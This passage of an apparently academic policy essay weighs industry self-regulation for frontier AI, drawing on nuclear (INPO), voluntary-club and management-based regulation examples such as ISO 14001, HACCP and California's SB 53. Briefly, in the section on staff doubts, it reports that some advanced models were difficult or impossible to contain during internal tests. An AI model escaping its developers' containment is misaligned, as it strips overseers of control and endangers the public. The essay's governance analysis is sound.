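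**Shared reputation.** Thomas cites a finding that 80% of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows, which suggests the kind of general distrust that Nash found behind industry codes. The events of April 2026 are more direct evidence that one company's model can create trouble for the others, at least in politics. Soon after Anthropic restricted Mythos, the White House considered an order covering every developer's risky models.

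It is less clear that customers would punish the whole industry for a serious accident at one developer. They might abandon frontier models altogether, or they might switch to a competitor, which would give rivals a much weaker reason to police one another. AI has had no accident comparable to the Bhopal disaster, and the breach at Hugging Face was too small to show how customers would react.

**Private and public interest.** Most of the evidence suggests that private and public interests do not align in frontier AI. Thomas argues that a company which spends longer on safety releases later, loses customers, and may then lose the investors who pay for its next model. In early 2026 Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Thomas, OpenAI responded to the same pressure by cutting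 the time it spent testing models before release. OpenAI's framework also allows weaker safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections.

OpenAI delayed Astra, and a model that nobody can control endangers its own developer first. Many people at OpenAI and Anthropic seem to see this danger. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful unreleased models can be safely released. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the Axios report, *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models*, staff were debating whether to keep future models internal, sell only narrower products, or stop training more powerful ones.

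These doubts are partly good news, because the companies depend on people who understand the systems and share the public's concern. But the companies trained the models anyway, and some sources said the most advanced ones were difficult or even impossible to contain during internal tests. Employees' worries evidently weren't enough to stop the race before then.

In the United States, the threat of government action is real but modest, since the state laws carry small penalties and the federal government has been trying to weaken those laws. None of them yet provides the routine surveillance that Short and Toffel found effective. The European Commission has stronger powers.

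Short and Toffel also found that commitments are more durable when companies make them without an explicit threat of sanctions. No government had explicitly threatened the Seoul signatories, so their commitments should have been more durable than concessions made after the White House threat. Several signatories still failed to publish a framework, which may be because nobody checked whether they kept a promise they had made freely.

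Self-regulation works better when outsiders can see what firms do. King and Lenox could do their study only because federal law forced factories to publish their emissions. Frontier developers disclose much less, and outsiders usually learn about an unreleased model when its developer announces it or an employee talks to a journalist. The outside assessors now working within OpenAI are an improvement, though they are there at OpenAI's invitation. Observing the results that matter most, avoided catastrophes, is a harder problem than getting access.

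**Sanctions on members.** The Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates risk management among its members, is the closest thing frontier AI has to an industry association. Thomas writes that every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to it, apparently not counting Chinese companies. The Forum has no statutory authority and membership is voluntary, whereas American brokers must belong to their industry's self-regulatory body to trade. Ball warns that developers may violate antitrust law even by sharing safety information directly, and an agreement among competitors to delay a dangerous model would presumably be riskier.

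### Where the comparison with INPO breaks

INPO is an attractive model for AI because frontier developers, like nuclear operators, are few, technically sophisticated and exposed to rare but catastrophic accidents, and governments struggle to match their expertise. But INPO also relied on features of the electricity business that the AI industry lacks.

Inspections by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) worked partly because government regulation limited competition between utilities. An engineer from one utility could spend two weeks inside another's plant and bring home good ideas without taking its customers. If Google sent engineers to inspect an unreleased Anthropic model, they would learn a direct competitor's methods, so INPO's reliance on borrowed staff would be hard to copy. Independent assessors such as METR avoid this problem, but they can't exert the same pressure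 as a group of fellow chief executives.

The offshore oil industry shows how hard it can be to copy INPO. It had just had a disaster, and it had money and a shared reputation to protect. *Changing Business as Usual* recommended that it set up a similar institute, separate from its lobbying association. But oil companies were more numerous and varied than nuclear operators, and had trade secrets to guard. The Oil & Gas Journal, in *The spill report*, pointed out that collective action also raised antitrust concerns, which are less of a problem for regulated utilities. Five years later, the National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (2016) was still urging the industry to carry out the recommendation. Frontier AI resembles oil more than nuclear power in its competition and secrecy, though not in its number of firms.

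INPO's inspectors also understood what they were inspecting. American reactors used a small number of known designs at fixed sites, so an experienced operator could recognise bad maintenance. Frontier AI developers are still working out what counts as adequate control of their most capable models. Their technology also moves faster. OpenAI released Astra within five weeks of announcing that the model might be Critical, while a single INPO inspection took five or six weeks.

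Insurance would also have less influence on AI developers than it had on nuclear utilities. The utilities' mutual insurer covered damage to their own plants, so they had a direct interest in keeping premiums low. Most of the losses from an AI catastrophe would fall on other people. Thomas points out that these losses could exceed everything a developer owns, so developers will tend to discount them. Thomas also notes that even nuclear power has only $500 million of private cover per policy, with government cover above that.

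Finally, INPO included every American nuclear utility, and no foreign company could take their customers by running a reactor less carefully abroad. A foreign AI developer can take customers from American developers in much the same way.

### The case for optimism

Some of these obstacles may be less serious than they seem. The nuclear industry was also fragmented before Three Mile Island. Rees writes, in a passage that the oil spill commission quotes, that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". INPO created some of the industry's cohesion, so rivalry among AI developers today doesn't prove that they could never police one another.

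Self-regulation could start without every developer taking part. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three companies planning a joint standards body, are among those with the most to lose if a disaster led governments to halt frontier development. By Olson's reasoning, they might find it worthwhile to pay for serious inspections even if smaller competitors contributed nothing. Ball expects the leading firms' practices to become a benchmark for the rest. The companies could build on the assessments that outsiders already conduct at OpenAI, probably with support from employees worried about unreleased models. State officials and the European Commission already have some powers that they could strengthen if the companies failed.

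I find this case plausible for sharing methods and setting common tests, where all developers can gain, but much less convincing for stopping a release. Philadelphia Electric changed its management only after its peers had condemned its plans and a regulator had closed its plant. The new standards body would have that kind of influence only if its founders were willing to report one another and some government had the power to act on the reports. The nuclear industry agreed to such an arrangement after an accident that destroyed a reactor but killed nobody, and AI developers can't count on getting a warning that mild.

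## Voluntary commitments as clubs

A reputation shared by a whole industry gives each firm only a weak reason to pay for safety, since rivals that pay nothing benefit too. Some voluntary schemes try to solve this by creating a reputation that only members share. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash 2013) explains such schemes with the economic theory of clubs. The work is about environmental programmes, but the theory applies easily to the promises that AI developers have made since 2023.

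### Why a good name is a club good

A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for everyone else, and excludable if the provider can keep people out. A sandwich is both, and clean air is neither. A club good is excludable but not rival, like a film in a half-empty cinema, where one more viewer takes nothing from the others but the owner can still require a ticket. A hygiene label for restaurants is also a club good, because one restaurant's sticker doesn't use up another's and the certifier can refuse a sticker to anyone who hasn't joined. The main burden on members is meeting the standard, and any fee is usually small by comparison.

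A firm could also behave well and say so without joining a club, but outsiders often can't check the claim, and the firm can drop its policy whenever it likes. A club's rules are harder for one firm to change, and a label that many firms use becomes better known.

The club must then decide how much to demand. A lax standard attracts many members, but the label soon means little. A strict standard makes the label credible but puts off firms for which the burden outweighs the reward, and it may attract only firms that already met it, in which case the club changes nothing. Some clubs set several levels, such as the LEED scheme for green buildings, which has four, from Certified to Platinum. Government-run clubs face the same trade-off. Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, found that the American environmental programmes offering the most relief from regulation tended to have the fewest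 members, presumably because they also demanded the most of members.

Firms outside a club can still free ride on it, and members can shirk by displaying its label without doing the work it requires.

### Swords, and when a member complies

Potoski and Prakash call a club's defences against shirking its "swords". They list three: outside audits, disclosure of members' conduct, and sanctions on members that don't meet their commitments.

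Suppose membership is worth *b* to a firm and complying costs *c*. A firm that complies gains *b* − *c*. A firm that shirks saves the cost, but with probability *p* the club catches it, withdraws the label and imposes a penalty *s*. Its expected gain is then (1 − *p*)*b* − *ps*. Complying is at least as good as shirking when

*p*(*b* + *s*) ≥ *c*

Suppose, for illustration, that *b* = 10 and *c* = 4. If the only punishment is losing the label (*s* = 0), the chance of detection must be at least 0.4. If the club can also impose a penalty of 30 (*s* = 30), a chance of 0.1 is enough. A club that can run only a few audits can therefore compensate with heavy penalties. If a stricter standard raises *c* to 8, the required chance of detection doubles in both cases.

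The benefit *b* should include only what members get and outsiders don't. Suppose the public gives the whole industry credit for the club, so that non-members receive 7 of the 10. Joining then adds only 3, which is less than the cost of 4, so an honest firm stays out. A firm willing to shirk may still join, because with no penalty and a one-in-ten chance of detection, it can expect to gain 2.7 at no cost.

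A club with weak monitoring and enforcement can attract poor performers. Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared several trade associations' schemes in 2003 and found that some attracted an industry's cleaner firms and others its dirtier ones. Lenox suggests that riskier firms may value membership more because it works as a kind of insurance. After an accident, a member can tell a court that it followed the same practices as its peers and so wasn't negligent. Attracting poor performers can still be useful if the club makes them improve, since they have the most room to do so.

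The inequality also assumes that firms shirk because they gain from it. Some firms, especially small ones, fall short because they don't know how to comply, and they need training more than threats.

### What an audit achieved

The best-studied club is ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization launched in 1996. To earn the certificate, a plant must review its environmental practices, draw up a plan, assign responsibilities and have a way to correct problems. The standard sets no limit on pollution. Setting up the system and having it audited cost roughly $25,000 to $100,000 per plant. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) describes the club's monitoring and sanctions as weak, with audits but apparently no penalties for members that fail to comply.

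In a companion study, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash examined 3,709 American plants subject to clean air rules, of which 151 held the certificate by December 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that each plant spent in violation. Because plants that seek a certificate may differ from those that don't, the researchers first modelled which plants joined, using factors such as past violations, inspections, size and emissions, and then adjusted for those differences. They estimated that joining cut the time in violation by about seven percentage points, or 25 days a year. The effect was slightly smaller among plants with perfect records.

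The unadjusted gap was much smaller. Certified plants spent 11.4% of the time in violation and uncertified plants 12.5%, so most of the estimated effect comes from the adjustment. The adjustment relies partly on the assumption that a plant's emissions affect its compliance only by making it more or less likely to join. The result held when Potoski and Prakash relaxed this assumption, but it then depended on the assumed shape of a statistical distribution. They also couldn't tell which plants belonged to other voluntary schemes.

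A plant can also obey the rules without polluting less. Potoski and Prakash's later review cites modest environmental improvements among certified plants in several countries, but *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, by Nemati, Zheng and Hu, lists four studies that found no relationship between certification and performance. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program had no compulsory outside audits in its first decade and did not speed up its members' environmental progress. The contrast with ISO 14001 fits the theory, but audits may not explain it, because the two schemes differ in other ways and the studies measured different outcomes.

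### Three clubs for AI developers

AI developers have joined several arrangements that work like clubs, though none has strong swords.

| Club | What members take on | Swords | Who joined | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Eight commitments, including expert attacks on their own models, security for model weights and public reporting | Some disclosure; no monitoring or penalties | 16 companies | xAI and the Chinese developers |
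| Seoul commitments (2024) | Publishing a safety framework and following it | Disclosure | 20 companies, including China's Zhipu AI and Minimax | DeepSeek |
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Contributing to joint work on safety | Control over entry; no legal power to punish | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | xAI and the Chinese developers |

The White House recruited seven companies in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple a year later. The first version of the commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a company behind the frontier could have signed without taking on any obligations. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. That made the commitments meaningful for the new members, but some of the terms still suited them poorly. Several of these companies largely don't develop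 models, yet they promised to protect model weights.

The Seoul commitments set a more specific standard. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) summarises them as three outcomes companies should achieve: managing severe risks, being accountable for doing so, and being open about how. Companies were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Six of the twenty signatories still had no framework when METR counted after the summit. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered on-device AI.

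Anyone could see that these frameworks were missing, so detection was almost certain. But the commitments have no procedure for removing a signatory, and a company that published nothing could still call itself a signatory. The inequality assumes that a shirker loses the label when caught. If it keeps the label and faces no other penalty, even certain detection gives it no reason to comply.

The Frontier Model Forum is the most selective of the three. According to its *Membership* page, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a proven commitment to safety and is willing to contribute. A careful but small developer can't get in, so membership is at least as much a sign of a company's size as of its conduct. In March 2025 the Forum announced an agreement for members to share information, which now covers threats to frontier models and vulnerabilities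 in them. The Forum can withhold this information from non-members, and it is useful to members even if no customer has heard of the Forum.

### How well companies kept their word

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of the 2023 commitments. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each of the 480 cases independently and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

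The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero. The paper elsewhere gives this average as 22.9%, which is impossible with eleven zeros and a top score of 66.7%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government.

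These scores measure published evidence, which the companies had mostly not promised to provide. A developer with excellent but secret security would score zero for security. The method is generous in other places. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them make no models that produce either. The study also doesn't establish what companies would have done without the commitments, so it can't show that signing changed anything.

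The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other ten companies. The Forum may not be the reason, because all six had also been in the first group to sign, and the commitments suited them best. Companies could also meet one indicator by belonging to a body that shares information on risks, such as the Forum, but this accounts for only about three points of the gap. Inflection, the only company that signed in July 2023 and did not later belong to the Forum, scored 36.7%. One company is weak evidence, but its score shows that signing early didn't guarantee a good result.

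Evidence on the Seoul commitments is less systematic. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, rated each signatory and concluded that companies had fallen short, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. But it credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, among others, with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), by a group of independent experts, also found that companies' implementation of their frameworks could be mixed.

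### Who is the good name for?

A label is worth something to a company only if somebody rewards the company for having it. Consumers seem to offer little reward. When Potoski and Prakash interviewed managers at three plants with ISO 14001 certificates, only one thought that the certificate was a signal to consumers. But all nine environmental officials they spoke to recognised it, and American carmakers required suppliers to have one. Businesses that buy access to AI models could similarly require developers to have a label, which would raise *b* a great deal. However, a bank choosing a model can compare price and performance far more easily than safety.

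Investors may punish a firm for staying out of a voluntary commitment but not reward it for joining. Such a firm has reason to join but little reason to do more than membership requires.

Employees are much better informed. Thomas mentions a recent spate of prominent resignations from frontier developers over safety concerns, but people who work at a company can see how it behaves and hardly need a label. The label is more useful to people deciding whether to apply for a job.

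Governments are probably the main audience, since they asked for both the White House and the Seoul commitments. They can reward members without announcing it. The US Environmental Protection Agency promised no special treatment to firms that joined its 33/50 programme for reducing toxic releases, but one study found that inspections of participants fell by 6.6% while inspections of other firms rose by 8%. Governments can also turn their attention elsewhere. President Biden's successor rescinded his executive order on AI and left the 2023 commitments in place, but nobody had ever set up a way to monitor them.

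These outsiders can't easily tell a good member from a bad one. Wang and colleagues searched hundreds of documents, and their two scorers still initially disagreed on about a quarter of the cases. Lenox argues that when outsiders can't measure firms' performance or tell competitors apart, activists tend to attack the largest and most visible firm. In that case, a famous developer gains little from behaving better than its rivals.

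### Whether a weak club can become a strong one

Potoski and Prakash reply to critics of weak clubs that a scheme's origins matter less than its eventual effects. Firms may found a club to head off regulation and later strengthen it. The American forestry industry created its own label in response to a stricter one sponsored by environmental groups, then tightened its standard as those groups kept attacking it. Responsible Care also improved, and King, in the Tuck School of Business article, reports later evidence that its members had become more likely to have management systems that were reducing toxic waste.

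AI commitments have moved in the same direction, at least on paper. The 2023 commitments came with no monitoring, the 2024 ones required a public document by a fixed date, and the October 2026 commitment at the White House includes outside audits. The 2026 commitment followed months of negotiation over voluntary release standards. Stan (2026) reported on the negotiations in July in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the commitment as a path towards self-regulation but warns that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. In the inequality, audits should raise *p*, but a voluntary document adds little to *s*.

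The planned standards body might add more. OpenAI confirmed the plan on 15 September, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, and that they are modelling the body on FINRA, the self-regulatory body that American brokers must join to trade. FINRA can fine its members, suspend them or bar them permanently. An AI standards body without state backing could expel a developer but could not stop it from selling its models.

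A club can also loosen its rules after it has earned a good name, because reputations change slowly and outsiders may not notice. Potoski and Prakash suggest giving outsiders a say over the rules or requiring large majorities to change them. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, requires approval from two-thirds of the members who worked on a standard and three-quarters of all members voting. In a body with three founding companies, any two make up two-thirds, so a voting rule would offer little protection unless outsiders could vote too.

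## Management-based regulation and meta-regulation

Firms can leave a voluntary club or vote to relax its rules. A government that wants something firmer but doesn't know enough to write detailed rules can use management-based regulation, which requires each firm to make its own plan. This approach overlaps with meta-regulation, and the two are easy to confuse.

### A duty and a relationship

Management-based regulation places a legal duty on firms' planning. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides a firm's work into planning, acting and output, and classifies rules by the stage they target. A rule that targets planning gives firms much the same freedom as a rule on results, so people sometimes call it "performance-based", but the National Academies' *Summary Assessment* classes it as a rule on means. A restaurant that follows its hygiene plan therefore complies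 with the rule even if a customer gets food poisoning.

Meta-regulation is a relationship between an overseer and a firm that regulates itself. Coglianese and Nash write in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations* that a management-based rule makes the government a "meta-regulator", which directs firms to regulate themselves and keeps the power to judge whether they do it adequately.

Management-based regulation and meta-regulation can each exist without the other. The ministers who threatened British newspapers with legislation were pushing them to regulate themselves, but imposed no legal duty to plan. A legislature can also require plans without giving anyone the staff to judge them, and California's SB 53 comes fairly close to this.

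The Australian legal scholar Christine Parker developed an ambitious version of meta-regulation in her 2002 book *The Open Corporation*. In her account, a company learns to regulate itself in stages. Its leaders commit to responding to a problem, the company brings in people who understand it, and those people's concerns become part of ordinary decisions. The corporation is "open" if employees, customers, neighbours and regulators can challenge those decisions. The law pushes the company to examine its own conduct and justify its conclusions, and the regulator learns from the results and revises its approach. Under Parker's theory, an AI company's published framework would matter less than whether its safety staff can stop a release and whether outsiders can contest the decision to go ahead.

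Parker later became more cautious. In a 2007 essay on corporate social responsibility, she worried that a law that regulates only internal processes lets a company complete them without confronting the conflict between profit and the public interest. She concluded that the law must also hold companies to substantive goals. SB 53 is open to this criticism because it lets the developer set the level of safety.

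### When a duty to plan makes sense

Coglianese and Lazer base the choice between types of rule on how cheaply the government can measure results and how similar the firms are. They count firms in an industry as similar only if most operate in much the same way and their technology is stable over time.

| | Similar firms, stable technology | Varied firms or changing technology |
|---|---|---|
| Results cheap to measure | A rule on means or on results | A rule on results |
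| Results costly to measure | A rule on means | A duty to plan |

If firms are similar, the regulator can work out which practice is best and require it everywhere. If results are easy to measure, it can set a target and let each firm find the cheapest way to meet it. Sometimes the regulator can calculate results instead of observing them directly, for instance by working out a power station's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns. When firms vary and results are hard to measure, neither approach works well, and a duty to plan becomes attractive because firms know their own operations best.

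The matrix is only a guide. Coglianese and Lazer accept that planning may sometimes be best even for similar firms, if good management reduces the risk more than any technology the state could require. Stavins and Miller, in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, report a model in which planning also has an advantage when traditional rules would require the regulator to gather a lot of information and when the size of the risk is uncertain.

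One industry can also belong in several cells. The National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design* gives the example of American pipelines. Regulators understand corrosion well, so they require every operator to protect steel pipes with a small electric current. To stop pipes bursting, they set a formula for the maximum safe pressure and let the operator choose the steel and the thickness. The risk of digging damage depends on where a pipe runs, so each operator must write its own prevention programme, in addition to a compulsory call-before-you-dig service.

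### The planning cycle and what an inspector can check

Food safety is the best-known example of management-based regulation. American meat inspectors used to rely on the look and smell of carcasses, a method known as "poke and sniff", which can't detect bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore began requiring meat and poultry plants to use a planning system called HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points).

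Suppose a plant makes cooked chicken. It draws a flow chart of production and identifies salmonella as a hazard. It chooses cooking as a critical control point, a step at which it can remove the hazard, and sets a minimum temperature for the meat. Staff check the temperature at fixed intervals and record it. If a batch falls below the minimum, the plant must keep it off the market, find the cause and prevent a repeat.

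| Step | What a food inspector can check | What California officials can see under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the hazard | Whether the plant has missed a danger | Public summaries of risk assessments, and confidential summaries for internal use |
| Plan | Whether the control points and limits make sense | The published framework |
| Act | The production line itself, and samples of the food | Nothing directly |
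| Record | Temperature logs and other records | Reports of serious incidents, but no routine access to internal logs |
| Review | Whether the plant found the cause and fixed it | Material changes to the framework, with a justification |

Inspectors need different skills for different steps. Checking a temperature log is easy, but spotting a hazard that the plant has missed takes someone who understands microbiology. In 2002 the audit office of Congress found that the Department of Agriculture's inspectors, who were in every meat plant, could generally judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was sound. Two large inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. When specialists examined 47 plants in depth, they found significant violations in 44, and in 42 of those the hazard analysis was incomplete.

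The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates fish processors, had the opposite problem of too few visits. Its inspectors came once a year and examined one product line. In about half of cases, that line wasn't running that day, so the inspectors could check only the company's paperwork.

How often inspectors need to visit depends on what they are checking. An annual visit can establish that a food plant has bought a refrigerator, but not that it cleans its work surfaces when no inspector is present. Similarly, an assessor could check occasionally that an AI developer has installed secure hardware for its model weights, but would need much more regular access to check that staff respond properly to misuse alerts.

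### Why a firm might prefer not to look

A duty to plan is most useful when firms would otherwise not look for problems. Coglianese and Lazer describe this with a model in which planning costs a firm *C* and carrying out the plan brings it a gain *M*, which is negative if the plan costs more than it saves. The firm learns *M* only after it has planned. Without legal pressure, it plans if its expected gain, *E*(*M*), exceeds *C*, and then carries out the plan if *M* is positive. If the state adds an expected penalty *P* for failing to carry out the plan, the firm carries it out as long as *M* > −*P*, so it accepts a loss smaller than the penalty.

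A duty to plan is sometimes enough to change what companies do. Under a Massachusetts law, factories that use large amounts of toxic chemicals must study how to use less, but they don't have to act on the results. The theory is that many will find changes that save them money. In one survey, about 80% of factories reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified, although they may have overstated what they did.

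For other risks, firms have too little reason either to plan or to act. Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common case. For example, people who fall ill from contaminated food can rarely trace it to one plant, so HACCP requires plants both to write a plan and to follow it.

But a duty to follow the plan can discourage planning. Suppose planning has a 10% chance of revealing a change that saves the firm $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan if doing so costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning reveals a hazard that the state would force the firm to fix for $2 million. Planning now has an expected loss of $100,000, so the firm would rather not plan, even if planning were free. If the state makes planning compulsory, the firm still has a reason to plan badly or hide what it finds.

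The same incentive exists under SB 53. A large developer must follow its framework, so a test that reveals a dangerous capability can trigger expensive safeguards or a delay, while a test that misses the capability has no immediate consequence. The act does not specify how thoroughly the developer must test. OpenAI tests a version of each model that rarely refuses, which makes it more likely to find dangerous capabilities, but a developer less committed to safety could choose an easier test.

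### How well planning duties have worked

*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) studied the Massachusetts law together with similar laws in other states. Fourteen states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s, and the study followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the country to compare those subject to a planning law with those that weren't. Plants under a planning law reduced the total weight of their toxic releases by more, and were more likely to change their operations to produce less waste.

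This evidence is stronger than that from most studies of voluntary schemes, because individual plants did not choose whether the law applied to them. But states chose whether to adopt a law, and those that adopted one may have differed in other ways that also reduced pollution.

The changes that planning encourages seem to work. Ranson, Cox and colleagues, in *The Impact of Pollution Prevention on Toxic Environmental Releases*, examined 334,000 projects that American plants undertook between 1991 and 2012 to reduce waste at its source. The average project cut releases of the targeted chemical by 9–16% in its first year. Changing raw materials had a large effect, but better inventory control had no detectable effect. So a planning law could achieve a lot or very little, depending on which projects the plans produce.

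All of these figures depend on what plants reported, and plants had to report a chemical only if they used more than a threshold amount. A plant that fell below the threshold could disappear from the data while still polluting. Stavins and Miller report that this may explain up to 40% of the apparent fall in toxic releases in Massachusetts. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can also move the figures in either direction, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Closer monitoring may lead plants to report more honestly, raising the reported releases.

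The early results for food safety were encouraging but hard to interpret. After HACCP began, the share of meat and poultry samples containing salmonella fell by about 10–60%, depending on the product. Illnesses from seven kinds of bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer warn that these comparisons don't control for other causes. The government introduced limits on salmonella and E. coli alongside the planning rules, so the improvements can't all be attributed to planning.

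The evidence on chemical accidents is weaker still. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 40% fall in the chemical industry's damage claims between 1987 and 1997, but much of that period came before either of the federal planning rules. The rule for worker safety dates from 1992 and the one protecting the wider public from 1996.

It is also unclear how long the benefits of planning last. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, Coglianese describes the evidence on long-term effects as "less clear" and worries that firms may take their duties seriously at first but later treat them as paperwork. One reason, under the planning model, may be that a factory's first plan finds several changes that save money, which the factory gladly makes. Most of the remaining ways to reduce pollution cost more than they save, so the duty to plan then produces less unless the state also requires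 action. This could happen at an AI developer too. Better security for model weights protects the company's own property, but delaying a valuable model costs it money every week.

### Guardrails and leashes

In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum argue for applying management-based regulation to AI. They use "guardrail" to mean a fixed rule about how a developer must build a system or what the system may do. A "leash" allows more freedom but requires ongoing supervision. Under management-based regulation, a company would have to identify what could go wrong with its AI, set up procedures to prevent it, keep records and continue checking for new problems.

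Their argument begins with how varied AI is. The field includes self-driving cars, social media feeds and software that detects cancer. These systems differ in design and training data, and they cause different kinds of harm, from car crashes to discrimination in hiring, so a single rule would suit few of them. Testing for results works for some narrow products, such as AI-assisted brakes, but is much harder for a general-purpose model that people can use for almost anything.

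AI also changes quickly. Developers keep revising their models, and a system's behaviour can change when it processes new data. A fixed rule may therefore become outdated or block a safer design invented later.

Regulators know less than developers, so a rule that sounds sensible may fail. Coglianese and Crum give the example of banning developers from using race as a variable. A model could still discriminate by using postcodes, and the ban might make it harder for the developer to detect the discrimination.

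If this is right, AI belongs in the cell of the matrix where Coglianese and Lazer recommend a duty to plan. But Coglianese and Crum are writing about AI as a whole, and their first premise is much less convincing for frontier developers.

### Are frontier developers really so different?

Only about a dozen companies have published a frontier safety framework. The leading ones train large general-purpose models by broadly similar methods and worry about many of the same dangers, especially biological weapons and cyberattacks. They differ in some important ways, above all in whether they publish their model weights, but they have far more in common than a carmaker and a hospital do.

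Differences between firms also justify leaving only some decisions to them. Food plants choose their own control points because one has an oven and another has a freezer. SB 53 lets AI developers choose their own safeguards and decide how much danger to the public is acceptable. Differences between developers may justify the first, but they don't justify the second, because a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon is just as dangerous whichever company trained it.

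The case for planning still holds, because Coglianese and Lazer's definition of a similar industry also requires stable technology, which frontier AI clearly lacks. Few regulators could have written a detailed rule in the short time between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the model's release. Two of the conditions that Stavins and Miller list, the regulator's lack of knowledge and the uncertain size of the risk, also apply whether or not developers resemble one another.

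This points to a mixture of specific rules and a duty to plan, like the one for pipelines. The state could prescribe measures that suit every developer and are unlikely to go out of date soon, such as limiting which employees can copy model weights, or testing models with their usual refusals removed. It could leave developers to plan for dangers that change with each new model. Coglianese and Crum accept that specific rules can accompany a duty to plan, and suggest, for instance, that a regulator might require chatbots to give details of a crisis line when a user asks about self-harm. There is a case for more such rules for frontier developers than their article implies.

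Common rules carry a risk, because a flaw in a single compulsory test could mislead every developer. If developers use different tests, one may notice a danger that the others miss. Setting a common minimum would therefore be safer than making every developer use the same method.

The small number of frontier AI developers also weakens a practical argument for light oversight. No agency could closely study every plan under the federal rule on chemical accidents at work, which covers more than 25,000 sites. But an AI regulator could read a dozen frameworks in a few days and then spend months questioning each company about its own.

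### Who checks the plan

The regulator would still need to recognise a bad plan. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that whatever makes it hard for a government to write specific rules may also make it hard to tell what counts as good management. This is a serious problem for the argument that regulators should let companies write the plans because companies know more, since the regulator's lack of knowledge also makes those plans harder to challenge.

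The leash metaphor makes the need for outside oversight easy to miss, because the person holding the leash works for the company. Coglianese and Crum recognise that without continuing oversight firms may merely "go through the motions", and they call for audits by regulators or other outsiders. They leave much of the design open, including what information auditors should receive, whether developers should disclose test results to the public or only to the regulator, how specific the duties should be, and which systems the duties should cover. For riskier systems, they suggest that the regulator might have to approve the company's plan.

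Illinois will require annual audits, which partly address the question of auditing. Private auditors can bring expertise that the state lacks, but Coglianese and Lazer point out that these auditors have an incentive to go easy on the clients who pay them. The state then has to work out whether the developer complied and, if it didn't, whether the auditor should have noticed. Illinois's ban on fees tied to the audit's result removes the most direct incentive, but an auditor may still be lenient in the hope that the developer will hire it again the next year.

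Regulators still need expert officials when they rely on auditors. The meat inspectors had daily access to the plants and their records, but most couldn't tell whether a hazard analysis was complete. A state office that receives a summary of a frontier model's risks will be in a weaker position unless it employs people who could have done the tests themselves.

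## When the harm to be prevented cannot be observed

Even expert inspectors would struggle to judge whether an AI developer's plan works, because nobody can measure whether it prevents catastrophes. A food inspector can test a chicken for salmonella, but an AI inspector has no catastrophes to count, and their absence could be due to either the developers' care or luck.

### One fact, two conclusions

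Supporters of letting developers write their own rules can argue as follows:

1. A rule on results works only if the regulator can observe or calculate the results in time to act on them.
2. AI catastrophes are rare or have never happened, so there are no results to observe.
3. A rule on means works only if its author knows which measures prevent a catastrophe, and developers know far more about this than officials do.
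4. The state should therefore make developers write their own plans and follow them.

This takes Coglianese and Lazer's case for planning duties to its limit, from results that are costly to measure to results that nobody can measure at all. Sceptics draw the opposite conclusion from the same lack of catastrophes:

1. Self-regulation stays good only if something corrects the developers that do it badly. They might lose their reputation, learn from their mistakes or fear punishment.
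2. Reputation, learning and deterrence all depend on someone being able to tell good self-regulation from bad.
3. Until a catastrophe happens, careful and careless developers have the same record.
4. A careless developer can therefore carry on uncorrected.

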